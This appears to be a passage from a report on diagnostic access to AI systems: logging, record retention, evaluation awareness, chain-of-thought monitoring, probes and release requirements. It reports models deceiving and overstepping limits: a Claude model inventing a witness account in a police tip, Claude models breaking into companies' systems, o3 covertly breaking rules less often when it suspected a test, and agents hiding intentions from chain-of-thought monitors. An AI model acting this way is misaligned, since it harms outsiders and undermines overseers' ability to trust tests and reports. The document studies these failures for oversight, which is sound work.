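For closed models, Cesarano and Monperrus recommend contracts that commit the provider to a particular version and identify that version with a digital fingerprint. If the fingerprint changed, the newspaper would know the model was different. It would still have to trust the provider to send the fingerprint of the model that answered, since it can't compute one without the weights.

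### What traces leave out about authority

An execution trace can list everything an agent did without showing who allowed it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents and similar systems, all released since 2020. Of these, 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that covered the software around the model in enough detail, and one coder then judged how clearly each document described a set of functions.

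| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

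(Three rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one document.)

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that the traces mostly support debugging and test scoring. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised it to write to that recipient, which company policy permitted the message or who can retract it. Similarly, a code repository's history can preserve every edit without recording why a shared file was part of the task.

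The study did not count how many traces lack these details or inspect the logs of any working product. Companies may have unpublished controls, and there is little reason to describe a complaints procedure in a research paper about a new agent. The study also reports no check by a second coder. The table is therefore reasonable evidence of what people include when they describe agents, but much weaker evidence of what the agents' logs contain.

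Kasneci and Kasneci, in a perspective article with no experiments of its own, recommend recording, for every action, the evidence the system used, its uncertainty at the time and the specific rule that authorised the action. They also want separate software, rather than the model, to grant permission. This makes the record more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on the model's own account of why it thought an action was allowed. If the helpline's agent emails a correction to 2,000 subscribers, for example, the permission software can log the editor's request and the rule it applied.

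### How records disappear

Even a complete record may not last, partly because of privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than their purpose requires, and lets people demand its deletion in some circumstances. Readers using the helpline may type in their address or mention a criminal conviction that affects their right to vote, so the newspaper can't simply keep every question for ever.

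Contracts can also prevent records from being kept. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have agreements not to retain some customers' data. A hospital has good reasons to want such terms, but under them only the customer can keep the record, and if its software doesn't save the full exchange, nobody has it. When the model runs on the user's phone or laptop, the provider and the app's developer may never receive a record, and the only copy disappears if the user deletes the app. Uploading the logs would prevent that loss but compromise the privacy that people want from a local model.

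A company can also delete its records too soon. How long it needs them depends on how long failures go unnoticed. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) reports that, for one agent system in continuous use, people reading the output discovered about 70% of silent failures, meaning those in which no usable error signal reached a person. Thousands of automated tests missed most of them. In one case, the system received an error page and turned it into a fluent analysis of a "platform crisis", and someone reading only the analysis could not have known where it came from.

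Failures of this kind took between 13 hours and 60 days to detect, so a company that deleted inputs after 30 days would have lost the evidence for the slowest ones. Wu built an automated reader to find them sooner. In a test, it detected all six known examples but none of the four that followed a new pattern, which suggests that unfamiliar failures will still be found late. Wu built and ran both the system and the reader, and the timings may be very different elsewhere.

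### A false police tip found after ten weeks

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows what a company can recover when it keeps its records. In one incident it describes, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was in an automated test that required it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through the page's form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

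The test's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. In this case Anthropic could check what the model was authorized to do, because it had both the model's message and the instructions behind it. Comparing the two points to a gap in the rules as well as a fault in the model, which had made up a witness account.

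Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. They then found the tip in the website's records, where it had gone to spam without reaching an investigator. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

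If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, it would have found nothing. Under the newspaper's 90-day rule, it would have had 18 days left to investigate. The evidence was there from the first night, but nobody looked in the right place until later, which caused the delay.

Finding the right record can be hard when there are hundreds of millions of them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, it discovered a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

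Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic found the false police tip 19 days after it published this result. It considers the tip and the other actions in its October report much less serious than the break-ins, and a search for break-ins is not designed to catch a made-up statement on a web form.

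The saved transcripts also let Anthropic test explanations for the break-ins. Its researchers restarted the models partway through a transcript, changed the evidence the models saw and checked whether they acted differently. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After these experiments and a closer reading of the transcripts, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

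Anthropic ran these tests itself, so it had the transcripts, the instructions and the models. If a customer's agent had sent the same tip, Anthropic might have kept no record of it, and the customer would have had the tool calls but not the full reasoning.

### Who should see the record, and for how long

The main objection to keeping complete logs is privacy. A full trace can contain users' private messages, passwords and a minute-by-minute account of an employee's work. Shi and DiFranzo warn that developers and auditors may gain access to material they don't need, and that more recording can increase surveillance without helping anyone correct a mistake.

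They propose one common record for each action, with a separate view for each group of people who have a reason to consult it. For the false police tip, the views could contain the following:

| Who | What they could see |
|---|---|
| Developer | The detailed run, including errors |
| Auditor | The versions of the model, instructions and policies, the agent's permissions, and any checks or overrides |
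| Person who set the task | The form the agent submitted, and whether anyone can still withdraw it |
| Police | The text of the tip, the basis for sending it, the company responsible and a way to have it corrected |

All the views would carry the same identifier, so if the company gave the police one account and its auditor another, somebody could compare them. This helps people outside the company only if they receive the identifier. The agent would have had to include it in the tip, and the police could then have found out who sent the message without waiting for Anthropic to call.

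Limited views only partly answer the privacy objection. They let fewer people read the material, but the full record still exists, and a thief or a court order could expose it. The company could also relax its access rules later. Somebody has to maintain those rules, and an investigator may lose time getting permission to see more.

The company therefore also has to delete material, and Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting the retention period by type of action. Records of a search that changes nothing could be kept for a short time, and records of a payment or a message to an outsider could be kept for longer. Shi and DiFranzo would also preserve selected records once a dispute begins. This doesn't help when the affected person doesn't know anything has happened. The Philadelphia police could not have asked Anthropic to preserve a log of a tip they had never seen. So the ordinary retention period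 for actions that affect outsiders has to be long enough for someone to discover them. The January break-in took about seven months to discover.

Classifying actions in advance is also error-prone. The rules for the July test covered purchases and accounts but not form submissions, and a retention policy written by the same people could have had the same gap.

A company can also delete the sensitive part of a record and keep the rest. The newspaper could delete readers' questions after 90 days but wait a year before deleting the version tags, the identifiers of the fetched pages and the dates given in the answers. If someone discovered eight months later that an answer had given a wrong deadline, the newspaper could still work out which version had produced it and how many other readers had received the same date, but it could no longer see what any of the readers had asked.

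Sometimes the company that keeps a log has a reason to alter it. In *TRACCIA*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial tool that computes a digital fingerprint of the recorded content. Most of them work for the company that develops the tool. Any later change produces a different fingerprint, so an auditor who has the original fingerprint can detect tampering. The fingerprint can't restore deleted text or show that the log was complete. It doesn't always protect privacy either, because anyone who suspects that a record contains a particular phone number can compute the fingerprint of that number and compare it with the recorded one.

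## What internal access reveals that outputs do not

Complete logs show what a model did in a safety test, but not whether it behaved well because it recognised the test. This matters because the test is meant to predict how the model will treat real users. Researchers have compared a model's answers with its reasoning text and activations, and some have changed the reasoning or activations to see whether the behaviour changes too.

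### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It may appear in the text the model writes ("this looks like a safety evaluation") or only in its activations. Either way, the model may behave better than it would in real use.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI measured how often the reasoning model o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When the researchers removed the passages in which o3 reasoned about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

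The experiment requires editing the reasoning text. Comparing runs in which o3 mentioned a test with runs in which it did not would be weak evidence, because a scenario that looks artificial might also offer less temptation to misbehave. Editing keeps the scenario the same. A model's reasoning is part of the input for everything it writes afterwards, so a researcher can delete one passage, let the model continue from the altered text and count how often it misbehaves. An evaluator who receives only an encrypted block or a summary can't do this. They could tell the model in the prompt that the situation is real, but that changes the scenario and might make the model more suspicious.

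An edit can also disturb a model for reasons unrelated to the edit's meaning, so the two edits' opposite effects are more convincing than either result alone. The method works only on suspicions that o3 wrote down. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it tests models for AI companies and wants evaluators to have deeper access.

### Unspoken suspicion in Mythos Preview

For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic looked for cases where the model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. It used transcripts from automated audits, in which another AI model plays the user and sets up difficult situations, and discarded those in which the scenario mentioned testing or monitoring. It copied the model's activations at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before each reply, and passed them to an activation verbalizer, a language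 model trained to describe activations in words. Graders checked these descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness, and separately checked the model's reasoning and replies for the same signs.

| Signs of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The 6.5% is a share of turns (single replies), not of tests or conversations. The model showed unspoken awareness at some point in 28.7% of conversations.

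The full reasoning text showed signs of awareness of being tested in 1.1% of turns, while the verbalizer showed them in 6.8%. But the verbalizer missed nearly three quarters of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test. One likely reason is that Anthropic examined only a single position before each reply, so the verbalizer could not catch a suspicion that arose during the reply. An evaluator therefore needs both the text and the activations.

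In one scenario, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace, and a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation as if the danger were real, but the verbalizer's description of the model's activations included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

As a control, Anthropic applied the method to 465 transcripts of its staff using Claude Code. It found unspoken awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) and spoken awareness in none. False alarms therefore seem rare in ordinary programming, though Anthropic warns that they could be more common in high-stakes conversations. A simpler probe agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

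Anthropic also examined whether the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. It recorded activations for pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they described a test, and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. It then weakened that direction in every layer while an early version of Mythos Preview went through the audits. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose slightly, with no severe cases, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Weakening random directions had smaller effects or none. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without intervention.

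The ordinary audits therefore made this early version look somewhat safer than it was, mainly on misuse. An outside evaluator who saw only the model's outputs could not have measured the difference.

### Turning activations into sentences

The verbalizer is one half of a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works. The verbalizer receives one activation **h** and writes a short description of it. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. The researchers train both models to make the reconstruction **ĥ** as close as possible to the original, and measure their success as

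1 − E‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² / E‖**h** − **h̄**‖²

where **h̄** is the average activation and E means the average over many examples. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its method found signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time in a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while programming. The model's outputs never mentioned a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, and below 1% in conversations from Anthropic's public chat service.

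The 16% can't be compared with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview because it comes from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, and counts whole transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. If the tokens were independent, a rate of 0.35% per token would flag 16% of transcripts. Sampling more tokens would have produced a higher figure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their measure is useful for comparing tests but is not the probability that the model suspects it is being tested.

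The measure passes several checks when used for comparison. It flagged two of 50 Claude Code transcripts from real work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Ten of 16 evaluations scored above 5%, and in seven of these the model never mentioned a test. Measured awareness rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal direction representing being tested, and fell when they weakened it. Rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests lowered it or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

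The descriptions also contain made-up details. One referred to a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Readers can catch such mistakes by checking the transcript, but they can't check statements about what the model was thinking that way. The researchers therefore trust broad themes that recur across several tokens more than single details, and look for confirmation by other methods. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, which rules out describing every token of a long run.

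Even so, the tool has helped find the causes of faults. In one experiment, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. That answer alone doesn't show whether the model misread the tool's result, ignored it or decided to hide it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that result. References to deception appeared only when it wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an output, also showed that the model relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool. An engineer would want the same test if the voter helpline fetched a page with the right deadline and still gave the wrong one.

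In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions of the model's activations long before the reply, and in one transcript before any obvious clue in the question. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. The activations suggested the cause, but the researchers needed the training data to confirm it.

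Anthropic also tested the tool on a model that it had trained to have a hidden motive. AI auditors that had the tool but no access to the training data discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other instruments for reading activations. But when the auditors could search the part of the training data that described the motive, a plain text search worked well and the tool added nothing.

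### Faithfulness and monitorability

Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect or predict some behaviour. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) draws this distinction, noting that reasoning can be monitorable without having caused the decision. If the helpline's model always writes "I'm fairly sure" before a wrong date, the newspaper can use the phrase as a warning even if it does not explain the error.

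Li and colleagues show with two experiments why neither property is evidence for the other. The first uses the same analyses of security flaws, where changing an internal direction gave modest evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the computation. Three AI judges graded these analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They were given the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference solution, but agreed with the human grade in only 42% of cases. Always choosing "correct" would have matched the human grade in 53%. In one case the judges accepted an explanation of a memory error that was wrong about how the program finds the end of a text. Because the judges had the relevant information, their failure doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful.

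In the second experiment, the prompt attributed a wrong answer to an authority such as a Stanford professor. An AI monitor correctly identified whether the model had been swayed in all 22 selected cases, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well. Seven attempts to find a specific place in the network that controlled the effect failed. Perfect monitoring didn't require the reasoning text, and it didn't show that the text was faithful. Both experiments are small, but a single counterexample is enough to show that one property doesn't guarantee the other.

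A researcher testing faithfulness has to look for the causes of the model's output, for example by editing the reasoning or the activations. A researcher testing monitorability needs a named monitor, new cases and a simple baseline. A better monitor can improve the monitorability result without any change to the model.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also used misleading hints, to measure how much open-weight reasoning models leave out of their text. It found that a monitor that read only the answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence. In 11.8% of all cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. Models rarely mentioned a hint only in the answer (0.5%). Raw reasoning therefore contains much of what the answers omit, but an acknowledgement does not prove that the reasoning is faithful,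 because the hint may have influenced the model in a way the model did not describe.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same gap in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used it to separate real conversations from test questions. At its best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 for every model (guessing would score 0.5). Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no suggestion that the conversation might be a test, and the probe's scores barely predicted which responses contained one (the correlation stayed below 0.19).

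The correlation may be weak because the models mentioned tests so rarely that the probe had little to predict. The probe may also have picked up differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary conversations, which a model can represent without representing that it is being tested. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four models towards the "evaluation" side, three of the models mentioned tests more often, so the direction has some causal effect on what those three write.

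Monitorability also varies between models and with training. OpenAI found that a longer chain of thought is easier to monitor. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's models tended to be more monitorable than other companies' models at maximum reasoning effort, on tests that OpenAI designed. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) compared OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b with a version trained to control its reasoning. The trained version often completed a side task without mentioning it in its reasoning, even when nobody had told it to hide anything. Shorter reasoning explained only part of the difference.

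### Summaries in place of the raw reasoning

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the hidden reasoning of several Claude models is about five times as long as the summary customers can read. Much of a long chain of thought may be repetition, but the summary could also omit the only sentence that shows signs of sabotage. The difference in length therefore doesn't tell us what share of problems a monitor would miss by reading only the summary.

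*How does information access affect LLM monitors* found that AI monitors given less information often outperformed those given all the reasoning and tool calls. Extracting material from the record before evaluating it helped in some settings, and in one sabotage test it raised the detection rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next best approach.

A good summary could therefore help a monitor, but only if its writer has the monitor's task in mind. Providers write their summaries for a general reader. A newspaper looking for where the model chose between two dates needs different passages from an auditor looking for sabotage. With the raw text, each can extract what it needs and go back if the first attempt misses something.

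There is little direct evidence of how many problems a monitor misses because it reads a summary. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes an experiment by Algaba and colleagues on predicting whether a model's answer is correct. How much summaries or full reasoning helped depended substantially on the reader's ability and on whether the reader could see the prompt, so a single percentage would be misleading. The 55.4% from the hint experiments doesn't measure this either, because those monitors read answers, not summaries. A direct test would give the same monitor the same runs twice, once with the raw text and once with the provider's summary. For closed models, the provider is best placed to run this test. Outsiders could try it with an open-weight model and summaries written by another model, though these might differ from a real provider's.

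### Whether probes only reread the text

One objection to using activations is that a probe may recover only what a careful reader could find in the text. Li and colleagues' security probes fit this objection, since they did no better than text classifiers. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* offers some further support. On nine tasks where an AI monitor did badly with unfamiliar kinds of data, probes often did better, but so did a method that only counts words, without using activations.

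The strongest evidence against the objection comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026). The researchers compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have the goal, so only its denial was a lie. The researchers removed the models' reasoning so that nothing in the text distinguished the lie from the honest answer. Their probe still caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

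The researchers trained the probe on about 153,000 other conversations, so it had not learned to recognise these two models. About half of the conversations contained a falsehood, usually one that a reader could recognise from the text alone. The probe's success on the hidden goals suggests that it had learned some general sign of lying, although models deliberately trained to deceive may carry a clearer signal than a model that becomes deceptive by accident. Other researchers had found probes ineffective in the same setting, so success may depend on a larger training set or a more complex probe. This one reads six layers and many tokens, whereas a standard linear probe reads one layer.

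The practical advantage was much smaller when the text did contain clues. In a test of whether AI agents were secretly pursuing a second task, the best probe scored 98.7% and the best text monitor 97.7%, where guessing would score 50%. In a second set of environments, the scores were 98.0% and 97.6%. The probes cost far less to run. However, the text monitors saw only the agents' actions, not their reasoning, and Hollinsworth and colleagues left out some strong commercial models that blocked too many requests. Probes can therefore compete with text monitors when the reasoning is unavailable, but it is unclear whether they add much for someone who can read it.

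An evaluator using this method would also have to control the conversation, not just read a copy of the model's activations. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and compared the probe's scores for the two replies.

### Whether training can remove the signal

A signal may stop working once a provider uses it to decide which behaviour to reward. The experiments in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior* show this for reasoning text by rewarding an agent for satisfying a monitor that read its chain of thought. A little of this training made the agent more capable and better behaved, but with too much, it learned to hide its intentions in the reasoning and kept cheating. Anyone reading the text would have seen fewer problems and wrongly concluded that the training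 had worked.

A provider can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this can happen, including accidentally exposing the reasoning to the system that grades the answers and moving the reasoning out of text and into activations. Even if the provider grades only the answers, training can also change the reasoning, because the same model writes both.

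It is less clear whether activations are safer. Apollo Research argues that they are harder to suppress through training than outputs are, but does not test this directly in an experiment. Heidari and colleagues found that the direction their probe used hardly changed across the later stages of training in two models, but training had not rewarded those models for escaping the probe. *Telling FIBS* has the same limit, because it trained probes on finished models and did not train the models against the probes.

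The objection therefore applies to any probe whose score influences training. A provider can reduce the risk, but not remove it, by keeping some probes for evaluation only. If it keeps retraining until such a probe raises no alarm, it may still end up choosing a model on which the probe doesn't work.

### Internals as a condition for release

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, accept that looking inside a model can reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. Their target is the demand that this evidence decide whether an organisation may use the model. They give three main reasons:

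- **Ability varies between similar tasks.** In one experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a harder one. Approval should therefore apply to a particular use, and an explanation of the model's workings doesn't show which uses are safe.
- **Society already trusts experts it can't see inside.** A hospital doesn't need a theory of a surgeon's brain. It relies on examinations, supervised practice, records of results, legal liability and the power to withdraw a licence.
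- **Finding a problem is different from fixing it.** In a clinical study by Basu and colleagues, there was a 53-percentage-point gap between how well researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internal state and how well the model's output dealt with it.

In place of a test of internals, they propose six conditions for each use: a defined purpose, a way to check the outputs, monitoring after release, a responsible organisation, a way for people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each condition *v*ᵢ counts as 1 if the organisation meets it and 0 if it does not, and the overall result is

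min(*v*₁, …, *v*₆)

A single missing condition blocks approval, however good the other evidence is. If the newspaper had no procedure for switching off its helpline, the result would be 0 even if an engineer could explain every answer.

For the helpline, this is a strong argument. The newspaper can compare each deadline with the state's official one, and the error rate matters more to readers than the mechanism. None of the experiments on internal access shows that activations could replace such checks. The 53-point gap also supports the claim that understanding a fault doesn't automatically fix it. But it also means the researchers could detect hazards in the model's activations that its output did not address, which is a reason to give an evaluator access even if nobody yet knows how to correct the model.

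The comparison with surgeons is weaker when a model can detect that it is being tested. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend a wider range of evaluators, including technical experts and the people a system affects. This helps if some evaluators design more realistic tests or observe the model in real use, but much less if they all see only outputs and the model recognises every test. Monitoring after release can catch frequent errors such as wrong dates, but it may catch a rare act of sabotage too late.

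They concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and that it is necessary where it provides the only reliable signal. The o3 and Mythos Preview experiments show that this exception matters, because both models behaved worse when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested. Such results can show that a reassuring test result doesn't reliably predict how the model will behave in use, though they can't establish that a use is safe.

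## How to specify diagnostic access so that it survives to release

A newspaper that wants to be able to explain its helpline's wrong answers needs a requirement specific enough that a release can fail it. "The system shall be transparent" is too vague because it doesn't specify who should be able to see what, or how quickly. Even a helpline that keeps no records could be said to meet it.

A checkable quality requirement names a user, states when it applies, and gives a measure, a threshold and a test. For the helpline, it could read:

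> When a reader, an employee or the monitor flags an answer, the duty corrections editor shall be able to retrieve the versions of the components that produced the answer, the tool calls with their results, and its monitor score. The editor shall be able to do this within 15 minutes, without a developer's help, for 90 days after the answer is given.

The monitor is a second model that the newspaper runs itself. It scores how well each date in an answer matches the fetched page. The numbers in this example are illustrative. A real newspaper would base the time limit on how fast it wants to publish corrections and the retention period on how long errors usually go unnoticed.

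| Part | In this requirement | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The duty corrections editor, without a developer's help | Only the programmer who built the log can find anything in it |
| Condition | Any flagged answer up to 90 days old | The team tests only with an answer from that morning |
| Measure | Minutes to retrieve the record, and number of missing items | Staff disagree about whether a record is good enough |
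| Threshold | 15 minutes, nothing missing | A search that takes three days passes |
| Test | The acceptance test described below | The first real test is a reader's complaint |

The requirement covers only what the newspaper can record, so it leaves out the model's raw reasoning, which the provider withholds.

### The acceptance test

The team tests the version it intends to release in three ways:

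1. **Completeness.** A script sends 300 varied questions to the helpline and checks that each record contains every item. A single missing item blocks the release.
2. **Accuracy.** Testers add a page with an invented deadline to the search index and give the instructions a new version number. The record has to contain that page's text and that number. A program that logs only "search successful", or copies an old version number from a settings file, fails.
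3. **Retrieval.** An editor who did not help build the system retrieves ten records that somebody else has chosen, against the clock.

The script needs a large sample because rare gaps are easy to miss. If a fraction *q* of records is incomplete, the chance that *n* randomly chosen records are all complete is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If one record in 100 is incomplete, a test of 60 records would pass 55% of the time and a test of 300 would pass 5% of the time, assuming the test questions resemble real ones. Ten retrievals by an editor are too few to estimate a failure rate, but enough to reveal a missing password or a confusing screen.

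The team can't fully test 90-day retention until 90 days after release. Before release, it can only check the storage system's deletion setting. After release, a script can try to retrieve some of the oldest records every week.

The helpline's product manager is responsible for keeping the requirement up to date and dealing with failed checks. The release gate is a step in the build pipeline, the automated process that turns code into a release. It stops the release if the script finds a gap, and only the managing editor can override it, which must be done in writing. The team repeats the completeness and accuracy tests after every change to the model, instructions, search index, filter or surrounding software. A shorter version runs every night in case the provider changes something without notice.

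A provider could write a similar requirement for activations. For example, a named safety engineer must be able to reload the exact weights behind any flagged request within two days, recompute the activations and reproduce the stored probe score to within 0.01. The test would use 20 old requests and would fail if somebody had deleted the weights, saved an incomplete prompt or changed the probe without keeping the old version. The provider would retest the probe on labelled examples after each model update.

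### When the assumptions change

Software can stop meeting a requirement even though nobody has changed the software. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, describe this with a standard formula from requirements engineering:

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

*D* is a set of assumptions about the world, *S* is the specification of what the system does, and *R* is the requirement. The formula means that the requirement holds whenever the assumptions are true and the system follows its specification. One of the helpline's assumptions is that the provider reports the exact model version with every response. If the provider stops reporting it, the helpline still does everything in *S*, but the editor can no longer retrieve the version.

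The newspaper then has three options. It can change the software, for instance to request a fixed, dated model and record its name. It can weaken the requirement and accept the model's general name and the date. Or it can apply the requirement only to models whose provider reports a version. Bennaceur and colleagues illustrate the approach with a simulated automatic braking system that failed to brake properly in some scenes with children or bad weather. They treated extreme fog as a sign that nobody had defined the conditions in which the system was meant to work.

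Restricting the conditions is sometimes right, but a team could keep restricting them until any system would pass. The newspaper should therefore list its assumptions next to the requirement and have somebody outside the development team approve any restriction.

### Finding the need and wording it

The worked example starts with an editor who needs records. In a real project, somebody first has to notice that need. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a four-step method:

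1. Describe how often people can intervene in the system and how much of its reasoning they can see.
2. Describe each person's authority and how they interact with the system.
3. Look for people who are responsible for a result but lack the information or power to control it.
4. Write requirements for the software and for the people that close each gap.

Their example is an AI assistant that reviews contracts. A paralegal has to approve its suggestions but can't trace them to a legal source. The method leads to requirements that the assistant show its sources and keep "detailed logs of reasoning steps", and that a senior lawyer carry out "periodic audits". The method identifies the right people and their needs, but it doesn't set a threshold for "detailed" or "periodic".

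Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 participants, 17 of them students, who wrote requirements for two hospital systems. Two experts rated the results out of 5 without knowing which method had produced them. The average score for consistency was 3.67 with an ordinary goal-based method and 4.46 with the new one. The score for linking each requirement to its origin rose by the same amount. Completeness barely changed (3.63 to 3.67), so the method did little to uncover needs that people would otherwise have missed. According to the published procedure, everyone used the new method second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Nobody has yet tried the method in an industrial project.

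Once a team knows what diagnostic access it needs, it has to word the requirement well. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) offers a guideline for requirements about explaining software to its users. Writers following it state the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome, and replace words such as "fast" or "appropriate" with measurable criteria. The researchers also built a tool that uses a language model to draft requirements and check them against the guideline.

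Six practitioners wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, though practice may again have helped. Eighteen developers who compared the results found no significant difference in quality. One of the tool's worst-rated drafts required explanations that would make a mathematics app easier to understand, without specifying which parts were confusing or how to check the result.

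Practitioners often ranked correctness among the most important properties of a requirement, but the guideline leaves it out because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a requirement matches the real need. Testability is also hard to judge from the wording. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) did not rate whether its sample requirements were verifiable, because too little was known about what the organisation could do. The newspaper should therefore try its acceptance test on a prototype before it agrees to the requirement. If retrieval takes two hours, the newspaper needs a better search tool or a different threshold.

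### Checking before release or during use

Some rules have to apply while the system is running. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, suggests rewriting each rule as a list of seven elements:

κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩

Suppose the helpline's agent can email corrections to 2,000 subscribers. The newspaper could fill in the list like this:

| Element | Correction email |
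|---|---|
| *a*, who acts | The helpline's agent |
| *x*, the action | Sending an email |
| *r*, what it affects | The subscribers |
| φ, the condition | An editor has approved the text, and the software has saved a complete record |
| δ, the decision | Send if the condition holds, otherwise stop and ask the editor |
| ε, the evidence | The approval, the text and the component versions |
| *o*, the owner | The product manager |

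It makes sense to enforce a rule during use if the software can check the condition beforehand, the rule needs little human judgement, and a mistake would be hard to undo. The email meets all three tests. An ordinary answer is easier to correct, so if its record fails to save, the helpline could still give the answer and alert the product manager.

In Koch's example, a company uses an agent to buy supplies. The software can stop any purchase above €5,000 until a person approves it. It can't determine whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly, so Koch leaves that to regular audits and human review. A requirement that people can replay the agent's actions involves both software, which has to record the actions as they happen, and people, who review them later.

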